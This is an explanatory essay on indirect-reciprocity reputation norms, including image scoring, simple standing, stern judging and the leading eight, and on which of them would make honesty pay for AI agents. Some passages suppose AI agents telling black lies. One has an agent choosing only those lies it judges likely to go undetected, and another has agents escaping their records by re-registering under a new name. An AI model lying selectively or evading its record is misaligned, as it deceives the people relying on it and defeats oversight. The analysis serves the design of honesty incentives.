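# Indirect reciprocity and honesty: which reputation norms would keep AI agents truthful

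## How can the opinion of third parties make honesty pay?

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone, or refusing to, because of how they treated others. For example, A helps B, C sees it or hears about it, and C later helps A. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, two parties who keep meeting repay each other's favours and injuries. The biologist Robert Trivers raised the possibility of indirect reciprocity in 1971, and Richard Alexander, who named it, argued that human moral systems grew out of it. Most later work builds on models that go back to *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), which showed that such helping can survive natural selection even if the same two individuals never meet twice.

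Telling the truth often resembles this kind of help. The speaker gives up whatever a lie would have brought, the listener benefits, and the listener may never get a chance to return the favour. AI agents that bargain or pass on information will often be in that position, dealing with a counterpart only once. For honesty to be in the speaker's interest there, someone other than the listener has to make it so.

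### Donors, recipients and norms

The standard model is the donation game, in which two players from a large population meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing, in which case neither gets anything. In a single round the donor does better by doing nothing. Yet a population of helpers gains b − c per act, while a population of refusers gains nothing, so each player does best by refusing while others help. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that researchers keep using this simple model because it removes direct reciprocity and isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise its opinion of the donor after seeing one act.

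Third parties' opinion of a player is represented as a reputation, which in the simplest version is either good or bad. Players need two rules to use it: an assessment rule, which determines the reputation a donor earns by an act, and an action rule, which determines what a donor does given the reputations involved. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calls this pair a social norm. Under a first-order norm onlookers consider only the act, while under a second-order norm they also consider the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation need not count the same as refusing someone with a good one.

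Third-order norms also take into account the donor's own previous reputation. With two possible reputations for the donor, two for the recipient and two possible acts, there are eight cases to judge and therefore 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Combining these with 16 action rules gives 4,096 norms, most of them nonsensical, as Sigmund (2015) remarks in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*. Four simple norms matter most for honesty: image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning. All four use the discriminator's action rule, which is to help recipients in good standing and refuse those in bad standing. They differ in how onlookers judge the resulting acts.

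### When helping pays

Suppose everyone in the population is a discriminator with a good reputation. One player is now the donor and will be a recipient on its next turn. The donor it meets then will know its reputation with probability q. A donor who doesn't know its reputation assumes it is good and helps.

If the player helps now, it pays c, and it will receive b later whether or not the next donor has heard of it. That comes to b − c. If it refuses, it pays nothing now and receives b only if the next donor has not heard, which comes to (1 − q)b. Helping is the better choice when

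b − c > (1 − q)b, or, after rearranging, q > c/b.

Refusing to help saves c for certain and loses b with probability q, so helping is the better choice when q exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, more than one donor in five must know whom it is dealing with. Nowak and Sigmund reached the same condition by following the shares of discriminators and refusers from generation to generation. They noted that it resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which helping a relative is favored when the degree of kinship exceeds c/b. Here the probability q of being known takes the place of kinship.

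The condition is necessary, but it does not guarantee that helping survives. My calculation above assumed that all the other players discriminate. If only a share x of the population does, then only donors who discriminate and know a refuser's reputation will refuse it, and over a long series of encounters the condition tightens to qx > c/b. At b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, discriminators must start out as more than 40% of the population. Below that share refusal takes over, so a norm of this kind cannot spread from a few adopters, however well it would work once established.

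Players must also interact often enough for a bad reputation to affect how others treat them. In Nowak and Sigmund's version, where each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in every round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 1.5 rounds if players know everyone's reputation (q = 1), about 2.3 if they know half of the others' reputations (q = 0.5), and 9 if q = 0.25. The required number grows without limit as q falls toward one fifth.

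In their simulations, cooperation fell sharply as the population grew and a smaller share of it saw each interaction. About ten randomly chosen players watched each one, which was half of a population of 20 but a tenth of a population of 100. A helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained, and only the population size varied. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average when it had 20 members, 47% when it had 50 and 18% when it had 100.

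The letter q can describe two situations, and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) finds that they lead to different conditions for helping. In the first, the next donor cannot tell what the recipient's reputation is. This is the case derived above, where the condition is qb > c. In the second, nobody sees the act, and the player's old reputation stays in force. The chance of observation then drops out of the condition, and helping is worthwhile whenever b > c. If onlookers see only half of all acts, a given refusal is half as likely to count, but the bad reputation it earns lasts twice as long on average, and the two effects cancel exactly. The cancellation requires players who stay around long enough and a population that shares a single opinion of each member, so it fails when players keep private opinions.

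### From help to truth

To apply this to speech, we need to define a lie and its payoffs. Economists do this with the sender-receiver game. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) uses a version in which the speaker privately rolls a die and reports a number to the listener, who then guesses what the die showed. The speaker lies by reporting any number other than the one rolled. A listener who believes the report repeats it as the guess, and a listener who disbelieves it picks one of the other five numbers at random. If the guess is right, both players get a baseline payoff of zero. If it is wrong, the speaker gets s and the listener gets r.

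Lies fall into four kinds, depending on the signs of s and r. The last column gives what Capraro and colleagues found when simulated players had no reputations and copied whoever earned more.

| Kind of lie | Speaker (s) | Listener (r) | What spreads without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gains | loses | Most speakers lie, most listeners disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | loses | gains | Most speakers lie, most listeners disbelieve |
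| Pareto white | gains | gains | Anything from no lying to all lying, depending on the payoffs |
| Spiteful | loses | loses | Everyone tells the truth and everyone believes |

The relevant lie here is the black lie, which gives the speaker a gain of c and a listener who believes it a loss of b. The truth leaves both at zero. If we set the payoffs from lying to zero instead, a speaker who tells the truth loses c and the listener gains b. These are the payoffs of the donation game, with telling the truth as helping and lying as refusing to help. Moving the zero point changes nobody's incentives, since each player's choice depends only on differences in payoff.

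None of the other kinds of lie fits. In an altruistic white lie, the falsehood instead of the truth helps the listener and harms the speaker, so a norm that marked down every false statement would penalise a form of help. Spiteful lies and Pareto white lies involve no conflict of interest between speaker and listener.

For black lies, the condition q > c/b means that an agent does better by being honest when the chance that its next partner would know about a lie (q) exceeds the gain from lying (c) divided by the value of an honest partner (b). Strictly, b is what the liar itself stands to lose on its next turn as a listener. In the model, this equals the harm to the victim because everyone plays for the same stakes, but outside the model the two can differ. An agent that can gain 6 from one lie, in a population where an honest partner is worth only 5, does better by lying even if everybody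 hears of it.

Online marketplaces are probably the largest working example. Sigmund attributes eBay's high level of honesty to a very simple system in which customers rate their trading partners and the site pools the ratings over six months. The site doesn't take the raters' own standing into account, so the norm is first-order.

### A running example

The example uses b = 5 and c = 1 throughout, and each turn as speaker is followed by one turn as listener. Payoffs are counted from the lie onward. An honest agent among honest agents loses 1 when it speaks and gains 5 when it listens, for a total of 4 per pair of turns. In a population of liars, everyone gets 0. A lone liar among discriminators loses nothing when it speaks. If its next partner knows about the lie, that partner sanctions it and the liar ends up with 0. If the partner doesn't know, the liar ends up with 5, which is more than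 the honest agent's 4. The sanction may take several forms, such as lying back or refusing to deal, and the example assumes that the target loses the full 5 in each case.

Agents also make mistakes. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the two most common kinds. An execution error turns an intended act of help into a refusal, and an assessment error makes the observer assign the wrong reputation. An agent that means to tell the truth but misreads a file and passes on a wrong figure has made an execution error. The listener still loses 5, and to an outsider the mistake looks like a lie. Under this definition, an intended lie never comes out true by accident. The running example sets the rate of each error at 1%.

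Errors this small barely reduce the incentive to be honest. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that under any second-order norm, when everyone is a discriminator, a good reputation is worth exactly b, because it lasts for an average of one turn as recipient. With errors, an honest partner delivers the truth 99% of the time, so a good reputation is worth 0.99b, or 4.95. Under either simple standing or stern judging, an agent that tries to tell the truth to a listener in good standing earns a good reputation with probability 0.9802, while an agent that lies earns one with probability 0.01, through the observer's mistake. The expected gain from trying to be honest is therefore 0.9702 × 4.95, or about 4.80, compared with an expected cost of 0.99.

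### Lying without reputation

Models that leave out reputation suggest that it has to provide nearly all of the incentive for honesty. In the 2019 simulations, the strategy of telling the truth as speaker and believing as listener died out for every payoff that makes a lie black. Believing survived mainly where the liar's gain was very small, and there the believers also lied. *Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) includes a case with the same five-to-one ratio as the running example, in which a lie gains the speaker 0.2 and loses the listener 1. Every run ended with the whole population using a single strategy. When anyone could meet anyone, about 80% of runs ended with everybody lying and nobody believing, and about 15% with everybody lying and everybody believing. In the few remaining runs, everybody told the truth and nobody believed it.

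Limiting whom the players could meet helped honesty somewhat. On networks of mostly local ties, honesty combined with belief took over in about one run in ten, and in nearly one in five on one network. The improvement appeared mainly when the liar's gain was smaller than the listener's loss, and even then most runs ended in lying. The same paper lists punishment, reward and reputation as topics for later work.

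Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, replaced the die with a coin and gave each player a fixed role. In their equations for an infinite population, the share of liars grows whenever more than half of the listeners believe, and the share of believers shrinks whenever more than half of the speakers lie, so the two shares cycle forever. Finite populations drop out of the cycle quickly, and the role with less at stake tends to win. In the running example, the listener has five times as much to lose as the speaker has to gain, so the listener would tend to lose.

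### Where the analogy is loose

A listener can disbelieve a message, whereas a recipient in the donation game has no choice to make. Disbelief gives weak protection when the message reports a die roll, because a listener who rejects the reported number still has to guess among the other five. With the stakes of the running example, and relative to a correct guess, the listener loses 5 by believing a lie, 4 on average by rejecting a lie, and 5 by rejecting a truth. If a share p of all messages are lies, the expected loss is 5p from believing and 5(1 − p) + 4p = 5 − p from disbelieving. So a listener should believe messages until more than five in six are lies. For a coin toss the threshold is one half, because only the true result remains once the listener rejects a false report.

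Past the tipping point the analogy reverses, because a true report to a listener who rejects it leaves the listener with the wrong number and pays the speaker as a successful lie would. Capraro and colleagues connect this with what Sutter called "sophisticated deception", telling the truth while expecting not to be believed. Telling the truth helps listeners only when they have enough reason to believe it, and reputation can give them that reason only if enough speakers are already honest.

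In the donation game, C uses A's reputation to decide whether to help A, but in conversation C may also use it to decide whether to believe A. A liar whom nobody believes loses some or all of the gain from lying. The calculation above omits this second penalty, so it probably understates how much a bad reputation hurts a liar.

Then there is detection. Onlookers can usually see whether a donor handed something over, but a lie may come to light late or never. An undetected lie is worse for the norm than an unobserved act, because onlookers do not leave the liar's old name in place. They take the lie for a truth and award a good name for it. Glynatsi and colleagues treat this as a perception error, in which a refusal passes for help with some probability ε, and note that defectors have every reason to bring such errors about. For stern judging, honesty holds up when

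b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)],

where μₑ is the rate of execution errors and μ the rate of assessment errors. Kim and Murase give the same formula for simple standing. In the running example it allows ε to rise to about 0.79, so nearly four lies in five could pass for truths and honesty would still be the better policy.

That figure is too optimistic because it takes ε as fixed, when speakers can choose which lies to tell. If an agent can judge in advance that a particular lie has a 90% chance of passing, telling it saves 0.99 and carries an expected loss of a tenth of 4.80, or 0.48. The agent will tell that lie and be honest about everything else. The calculation also leaves out late discovery. Reputation in these models reflects only the last act, so a lie that surfaces three turns later no longer affects the agent's reputation unless observers are willing to reopen old cases.

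Silence is the hardest part to fit into the donation game, because a donor has two options and a speaker has at least three, since it can tell the truth, lie or say nothing. Doing nothing in the donation game is the same as refusing to help, but how closely silence resembles a lie depends on the listener's alternatives. In the die game, a listener who hears nothing guesses wrong five times in six and loses 4.17 on average, nearly as much as the 5 it loses by believing a lie. A listener with a safe fallback, such as leaving a contract unsigned or asking somebody else, loses little from silence and a great deal from a lie. Adding a third action to the mathematics is fairly easy. Glynatsi and colleagues add costly punishment and say that further actions can be added in the same way, each with its own cost and its own verdict. Somebody has to choose the verdict for silence, and it will have to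 depend on who the listener is, since refusing to talk is also one of the obvious ways to sanction a known liar.

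## Why is a plain honesty score not enough?

Under image scoring, telling the truth improves the speaker's reputation and lying damages it, whoever the listener is. An onlooker therefore needs to know only the statement and the facts, not the listener's record. The obvious honesty score for AI agents works the same way, by counting truths and subtracting lies.

The trouble starts when an agent meets a known liar. In the donation game a sanction and a lie are the same move, so the agent can only sanction the liar by lying back, and the score counts that lie like any other. (A refusal to deal that onlookers didn't treat as a lie might escape the problem.)

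### The 1998 model

In Nowak and Sigmund's computer simulations, each of 100 players had a score that everyone could see. The score started at 0, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused, but always stayed between −5 and +5. Receiving help didn't change it. Each player also inherited a fixed threshold and helped anyone whose score was at least that high. A player with a threshold of −5 helped everybody, and one with a threshold of +6 helped nobody.

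In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so a player had 2.5 encounters on average. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The first generation had a random mix of thresholds. After 150 generations almost everyone had a threshold of 0, the strictest one that still lets a newcomer receive help, and by generation 166 all other thresholds had died out. Cooperation won even though players who refused to help often went unpunished. A player with only two encounters has a one-in-four chance of being a donor first and a recipient second, the only order in which a refusal can hurt it later.

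When Nowak and Sigmund gave one offspring in a thousand a random threshold, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed over ten million generations. While everybody is helping, nobody has a low score, so discriminators with a threshold of 0 behave exactly like indiscriminate helpers and earn the same. The proportions of the two then change by chance. Eventually there are enough indiscriminate helpers for refusers to exploit, and refusers spread until discriminators reduce their numbers. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the indiscriminate helpers.

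Their algebra shows how far the share of discriminators must fall before refusers can take over. In the simplest case, reputations are only good or bad, and each player lives for two rounds, acting once as a donor and once as a recipient in each. At the stakes of the running example (b = 5, c = 1), a few refusers die out at once if discriminators make up more than 2c/b, or 40%, of the population. If discriminators make up less than c/(b − c), or 25%, the refusers take over. Between 25% and 40%, refusers first multiply at the expense of the indiscriminate helpers, which raises the discriminators' share, and the discriminators then eliminate them. Refusers therefore do best if they turn up rarely, because frequent attempts keep returning discriminators to a safe share of the population. So a community of agents that hardly ever meets a liar is the most likely to stop checking over time.

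### Why sanctioning a liar does not pay

Discriminators and indiscriminate helpers earn the same only while nobody has a bad reputation. Once somebody does, the discriminator refuses to help and loses points for it, as Nowak and Sigmund noted. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein developed this into an objection to image scoring as a whole in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). Under image scoring, a donor's future treatment depends on its own score, not the recipient's, so a self-interested donor has no reason to look at the recipient's score. In their simulations, image scoring usually lost to a strategy based on standing, under which refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm the refuser's own standing.

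In the running example, an agent among discriminators meets a known liar. The score doesn't depend on who the listener is, so the agent has the same incentive to tell the truth as it would with an honest listener. Telling the truth gives up 0.99 for an expected gain of 4.80, which leaves the agent about 3.8 better off on average than sanctioning the liar would.

Nowak and Sigmund had already tested strategies based on the donor's own score. In one family, donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still below some target. When all scores were public, donors using the most common version helped recipients with high enough scores until their own score reached 1, and help was given in 55% of encounters. In another family, donors considered only their own score, which is roughly what a selfish player should do according to Leimar and Hammerstein's argument.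 Those donors helped in less than 0.1% of encounters, because a good score brings no benefit when nobody considers the recipient's score.

### What a few mistakes do to everyone's name

Without errors, the problem doesn't appear, because agents get bad names only when a real refuser is present. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd added errors to the model in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) and concluded that image scoring then cannot support indirect reciprocity, whereas standing can. Under image scoring, an honest agent that slips gets a bad name, the next discriminator it meets sanctions it, and that discriminator gets a bad name too.

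How far does this go? Let g be the share of agents in good standing in a population made up entirely of discriminators. Write e for the rate of execution errors and a for the rate of assessment errors. A speaker meets a listener in good standing with probability g and tries to tell it the truth. It fails to get a good name for this if exactly one of the two errors happens, which has probability

k = e(1 − a) + a(1 − e) = e + a − 2ea.

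With probability 1 − g the listener is in bad standing. The speaker lies to it, and gets a good name only if the onlooker makes a mistake, with probability a. After one turn the share in good standing is therefore

g′ = g(1 − k) + (1 − g)a.

Setting g′ equal to g gives

g = a / (a + k).

With both errors at 1%, k is 0.0198 and g is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34. So about two in three agents end up with a bad reputation, although no agent intended to cheat an honest listener. Only about a third of all statements are true, and the average payoff per pair of turns falls from 3.96 to 1.33.

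Reducing both error rates doesn't help much. Even if both fall to 0.1%, g is still about one third, because it depends on the ratio of the two errors. Unless something goes wrong, a discriminator ends each turn with the same reputation as its listener. It tells good listeners the truth and gets a good reputation, and it lies to bad ones and gets a bad one. Reputations therefore pass from listener to speaker, and errors determine which kind builds up. Assessment errors flip good and bad reputations at the same rate, so if they were the only errors, g would settle at one half. Execution errors only turn truths into lies. With perfect onlookers and imperfect speakers (a = 0), g falls to zero, because no assessment error ever restores a good reputation.

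Lower error rates slow the decline. If everyone starts in good standing and the error rate is 1%, the gap between the share in good standing and its final value shrinks by about 3% per turn. After 10 turns 83% are still in good standing, and after 50 turns 48% are. At a 0.1% error rate, the same decline takes ten times as long. A short trial of an honesty score could therefore miss the decline.

### Who replaces the discriminators

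A population in this state is easy to invade, first by agents that are honest with everyone and later by liars. The table below gives the payoff per pair of turns in the running example, with errors at 1%, for a mixture of discriminators and these honest agents. The last column shows what a single habitual liar would earn in that mixture.

| Share of discriminators | Discriminator | Honest with everyone | Lone liar |
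|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 3.86 | 3.91 | 2.50 |
| 21% | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 10% | 3.96 | 3.95 | 4.46 |

A lone agent that tells everyone the truth, even known liars, earns almost three times as much as the discriminators around it. As such agents multiply, discriminators meet more listeners in good standing, and their own reputations recover. The truth-tellers' advantage shrinks but lasts until discriminators fall to about 21% of the population. Only discriminators respond to reputation, so at that share the benefit of a good reputation just equals what an agent gives up by being honest. Below 21%, lying earns the most.

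Discriminators never earn the highest payoff in any mixture. They tell the truth to some listeners and lie to others, so their payoff always falls between those of agents that always tell the truth and agents that always lie. In the error-free model of 1998, only drift reduced their numbers. With errors, selection causes most of their decline, and drift is needed only for the last step. The liars then take over, with too few agents left who would sanction them.

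Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) call this collapse the "scoring dilemma" in *A model of local and global reciprocity*. Most theorists responded by moving to norms that take the recipient's reputation into account. Under these norms, whoever judges the speaker must know the listener's reputation at the time and, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out, something about the speaker's intent. An honesty score that didn't need this information would be easier to run, so it matters whether any version of one is stable.

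### Looking further back

One solution is to judge agents by more than their last act. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, let a donor see a random sample of the recipient's past acts and refuse only if the sample contains more than a set number of refusals. They include execution errors but assume that nobody misreads the record. With a sample of one, cooperation always decays to nothing, just as g does when a = 0. With a sample of two or more, tolerant discriminators can sustain it.

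In terms of honesty, suppose that agents check two past statements and lie back only if both were lies. If a share p of everyone's statements are true, an agent checking two of them finds at least one truth with probability 1 − (1 − p)². At a 1% error rate the share of true statements therefore settles where

p = 0.99 × [1 − (1 − p)²],

which is just under 0.99. One slip no longer costs an agent its name, because the other statement in the sample is nearly always true.

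Such a population must also resist agents that are more lenient or stricter than its members, which is harder. By Berger and Grüne's formula, the two-statement rule does so only when an honest partner is worth between about 25 and 50 times the gain from a lie. In the running example the ratio is 5, so an agent that demands two clean statements does better than the more tolerant members, because it gains from lying more often and seldom suffers for it. A rule that samples four statements and forgives one lie works for ratios between roughly 3 and 8, including the running example. So the number of past statements that agents check and the number of lies they forgive have to suit this ratio. Where no single rule does, a mixture of two adjacent degrees of tolerance is often stable.

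I would not lean on this too hard, to put it in a builder's terms: the margin is tiny.

In the four-statement case, tolerant discriminators out-earn agents that are honest with everyone by less than 0.0003 per pair of turns, out of a total of about 3.96. The difference is small because almost every listener passes the check, so the two kinds of agent nearly always act alike. In a small population, chance would easily outweigh it. The rule also needs a good start, because if the share of true statements on record ever falls below about 78%, a population of these discriminators ends up lying permanently. Berger and Grüne avoid this by giving newcomers the benefit of the doubt, but they note that their stability result does not show how large a disturbance the population could absorb.

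### Forgiving most lies

Another remedy is to forgive lies at random. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, call it Generous Scoring. An onlooker always gives a good name for cooperation and sometimes gives one for defection as well. In a large population the right probability of forgiving a defection comes to

1 − c / [(1 − 2ε)b],

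where ε is the chance that a third party misreads an act. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 1%, that is about 0.8, so onlookers should overlook four lies in five.

This much forgiveness removes the paradox, though it sounds far too soft. It lowers the benefit of a good name until that benefit exactly equals what an agent gives up by being honest. An agent facing a known liar then does equally well by lying or telling the truth, instead of losing 3.8 by lying back. Bad names also stop spreading. If the method that gave g = 0.34 includes this much forgiveness, about 99.5% of agents are in good standing.

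This indifference is also the rule's weakness, since an agent facing an honest listener gains no more by telling the truth than by lying. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by departing from it, but agents who do depart have little reason to return. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the stakes and error rates.

Schmid and Chatterjee's team also worked out when generous scoring can hold at all. The chance that the same two players will meet again must be at least

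c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)]

in a population of n players. For 50 agents at the running example's stakes this is about 0.5%, against 20% for generous tit-for-tat, the corresponding strategy for partners who rely only on their own experience. In simulations where players copied successful strategies, indirect reciprocity evolved when pairs met only occasionally, information about others was reliable and new strategies appeared rarely. Cooperation fell quickly once more than one player per generation switched to a random strategy. A marketplace whose operators keep releasing new kinds of agent may well be in that range.

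### Graded scores and familiar partners

Finer scales also help with errors, although the best-known recent result concerns more complex norms than image scoring. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) studied the leading eight, the norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found could keep cooperation stable despite errors. They replaced the norms' good and bad labels with scores from −5 to +5. Each judgment moved a score by one point, and players treated anyone at 0 or above as good, so one misjudgment could not turn a well-established good reputation bad. Players formed their opinions privately, missed one act in ten and misread one in twenty, with the same five-to-one stakes as the running example.

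With scores, three of the eight norms each made up more than 80% of the population in the long run, and a fourth nearly 70%. With plain labels, only one norm had done that well. But a longer scale is not always better, because a liar with a high score can keep benefiting from it for some time before it drops. The four norms did best with an intermediate number of levels, and one of them fell from 89% of the population with two levels to 46% with three. All eight norms judge an act toward a bad recipient differently from an act toward a good one, or take the donor's own reputation into account, so the experiment does not resolve the paradox of image scoring.

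Kawakatsu and colleagues keep image scoring but change whom the players meet. Each player has a few neighbours, whose last acts it remembers, and knows everyone else only by public reputation. A discriminating player plays tit-for-tat with its neighbours, repeating what each last did, and helps strangers only if they have a good reputation. An indiscriminate helper now does worse than its neighbours in local games, because it keeps helping after they have failed to help. This loss can offset its advantage among strangers. A refuser gains nothing locally, since its neighbours soon refuse as well, and strangers won't help it because of its bad reputation.

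The mixture has to be right. Too few local games let the indiscriminate helper in, and too many let the refuser in. For neighbourhoods of two, some workable mixture exists whenever

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2a)(1 − e)],

which at 1% errors is only about 1.03. The window narrows as neighbourhoods grow, and in large enough ones it can close altogether. AI agents that have a regular counterpart alongside a stream of strangers would fit the model fairly well. Agents that only ever meet strangers get no help from it.

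A record that lists only an agent's own acts has two further limits. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) studied large populations in which players see only such records of their partners. They required strict equilibria, where anyone who deviates does strictly worse, which rules out the indifference that generous scoring relies on. No such equilibrium supports cooperation if payoffs are submodular, meaning that cheating gains more against a cooperator than against another cheat. Lying plausibly fits this condition, since a lie gains most when the other side is honest and trusting. Cooperation is also impossible if players can erase their records, which an agent can do if it is able to register under a new name.

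## Which rules of judgment hold up when agents make mistakes?

A plain honesty score fails because onlookers count a lie to a known liar like any other lie. The natural fix is to make the judgment depend on the listener's reputation too. This gives four possible norms. Under all four, an agent earns a good reputation by telling the truth to a listener in good standing and a bad one by lying to it. The norms differ in which reputation an agent earns for each of these acts when the listener is in bad standing.

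| Norm | Truth to the good | Lie to the good | Truth to the bad | Lie to the bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Modellers study these four rules more than any others, according to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* Simple standing is the lenient one, since a speaker can treat a known liar however it likes. Stern judging requires the speaker to sanction a known liar, and a speaker that tells the liar the truth instead loses its good name, which is odd for a norm of honesty. Under shunning, a speaker loses its good name for any dealings with a known liar.

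### How many agents keep a good name

The method that gave g = 0.34 for image scoring works for all four norms, as long as everyone discriminates and reputations are public. Only one quantity changes, the probability s that a discriminator has a good name after sanctioning a known liar:

g = s / (s + k).

Here k is the chance that an agent gets a bad reputation after trying to tell the truth to a listener with a good one, which is 0.0198 when both error rates are 1%. Under image scoring and shunning, onlookers disapprove of the sanction, so an agent who applies it earns a good reputation only when they make a mistake, and s = 0.01. Under simple standing and stern judging, onlookers approve of it, so s = 0.99 and g = 0.99/1.0098, or about 0.98. The average payoff per pair of turns is 3.88 under simple standing and stern judging, and 1.33 under image scoring and shunning.

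The norms fall into pairs with similar results because a discriminator never intentionally tells a known liar the truth, so how a norm judges that act hardly matters when everybody discriminates. The difference between a population with 98% in good standing and one with 34% comes only from the last column of the table.

Reputations also recover quickly under simple standing and stern judging. If a false alarm gives every agent a bad reputation at once, they all lie to one another for one round, onlookers approve, and 99% end up with good reputations. Under shunning, by contrast, a population that starts with good reputations loses them at the same rate as under image scoring.

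### Stable and nearly useless

Shunning still resists invasion when agents make mistakes. *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2007) examined all 16 norms that judge an act together with the recipient's reputation. For each norm, it modeled competition among players who always help, players who never help and discriminators. Discriminating was evolutionarily stable only under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Under the other 13 norms, including image scoring, defectors took over.

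The running example shows why shunning passes. An agent that is honest with everyone loses 0.99 each time it tells a known liar the truth and gains nothing in return, and two thirds of its listeners are known liars. It earns 0.67 per pair of turns, half of what the discriminators around it earn. So no agent has a reason to change its behavior, even though two statements in three are lies.

An operator could rescue such a population by changing who does the judging. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reports that a public institution that broadcasts reputations can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging, whatever norm the society holds, provided the institution has the right size and strictness. For example, suppose a lenient panel of three judges assesses every act, each judge is wrong 1% of the time, and an act earns a good name if any one of them approves.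 An honest speaker then almost never loses its good name through a misjudgment, while a sanction is mistakenly approved about 3% of the time. Under shunning, this panel raises the share of agents in good standing from 34% to 75%. Ten judges would raise it to 91%, but nearly one ordinary lie in ten would also earn a good name.

### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 norms that may also take the speaker's own standing into account. They looked for norms that keep nearly everyone cooperating when errors are rare and that leave any rare deviant worse off. Eight qualified, and *The leading eight* (2006) gave them their name. The deviants in this test act differently but judge by the same rule as everyone else. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that a lone player cannot change an assessment that the whole population shares. Likewise, an agent on a public register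 can choose what it says but not how the register scores it.

All eight norms share five judgments. A speaker in good standing keeps it by telling the truth to a listener in good standing or by sanctioning a known liar, and loses it by lying to a listener in good standing. A speaker in bad standing regains good standing by telling the truth to a listener in good standing, and stays in bad standing if it lies to one.

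Two of these rules give agents a reason to be honest in everyday exchanges. The first gives a good reputation to a good agent that tells another good agent the truth. Without it, agents would lose their good reputations by behaving well. The second gives a bad reputation to an agent that lies to a good listener. Without it, every speaker would lie to keep the 0.99 that telling the truth gives up.

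A norm keeps bad reputations from accumulating if it approves of sanctions against bad agents and lets those agents recover by making amends. In each turn, an agent speaks once and listens once on average, so an agent that has just made a mistake meets about one speaker who sanctions it and gets about one chance to make amends. If onlookers approve of the sanction and accept the amends, the bad reputation is gone after a turn and has produced no new ones. If they condemn the sanction, the agent recovers but its sanctioner gets a bad reputation. If they refuse the amends, the sanctioner keeps its good reputation but the agent's stays bad. In both of these cases one bad reputation remains, so every new mistake adds to the total. For norms whose verdicts are partly random, Glynatsi and colleagues give the general condition that the chance a good player keeps its reputation after meeting a bad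 one, plus the chance a bad player regains its good reputation after meeting a good one, must exceed one. Image scoring and shunning fail because they condemn the sanction.

The last shared verdict, that an agent in bad standing stays there if it lies again, is less essential than the others. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe the "secondary sixteen", stable norms under which a player in bad standing regains good standing by refusing to help a good recipient. Applied to speech, this means a liar would redeem itself by lying once more to an honest listener. Because the player saves c by refusing to help, good standing is worth only b − c, which must exceed c. These norms therefore need b > 2c, while the leading eight need only b > c. The running example comfortably meets the stricter condition. Evolutionary stability alone therefore doesn't make a norm suitable for keeping agents truthful.

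### How a fallen agent comes back

Under the leading eight, an agent recovers its good reputation by telling the truth once to a listener in good standing, and an agent that slipped last turn succeeds about 98% of the time. An agent that alternates between lies and truths is still penalized for each lie, since it saves 0.99 by lying and then loses about 4.80 on its next turn as listener. Evidence from online trading offers some support for such a short memory. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) mentions a finding that publishing a seller's whole feedback history produced no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating.

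The eight norms differ in their verdicts on three kinds of dealings with a known liar. Each kind has two possible verdicts, which makes eight combinations.

| Norm | Good speaker tells a liar the truth | Bad speaker tells a liar the truth | Bad speaker sanctions a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
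| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under L1 and L2, two known liars who meet should tell each other the truth, because only that restores their good reputations. Under the other six norms, they should sanction each other. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) identifies L1 with contrite tit-for-tat, an older strategy from direct reciprocity. After a mistake, a player using it accepts the partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn.

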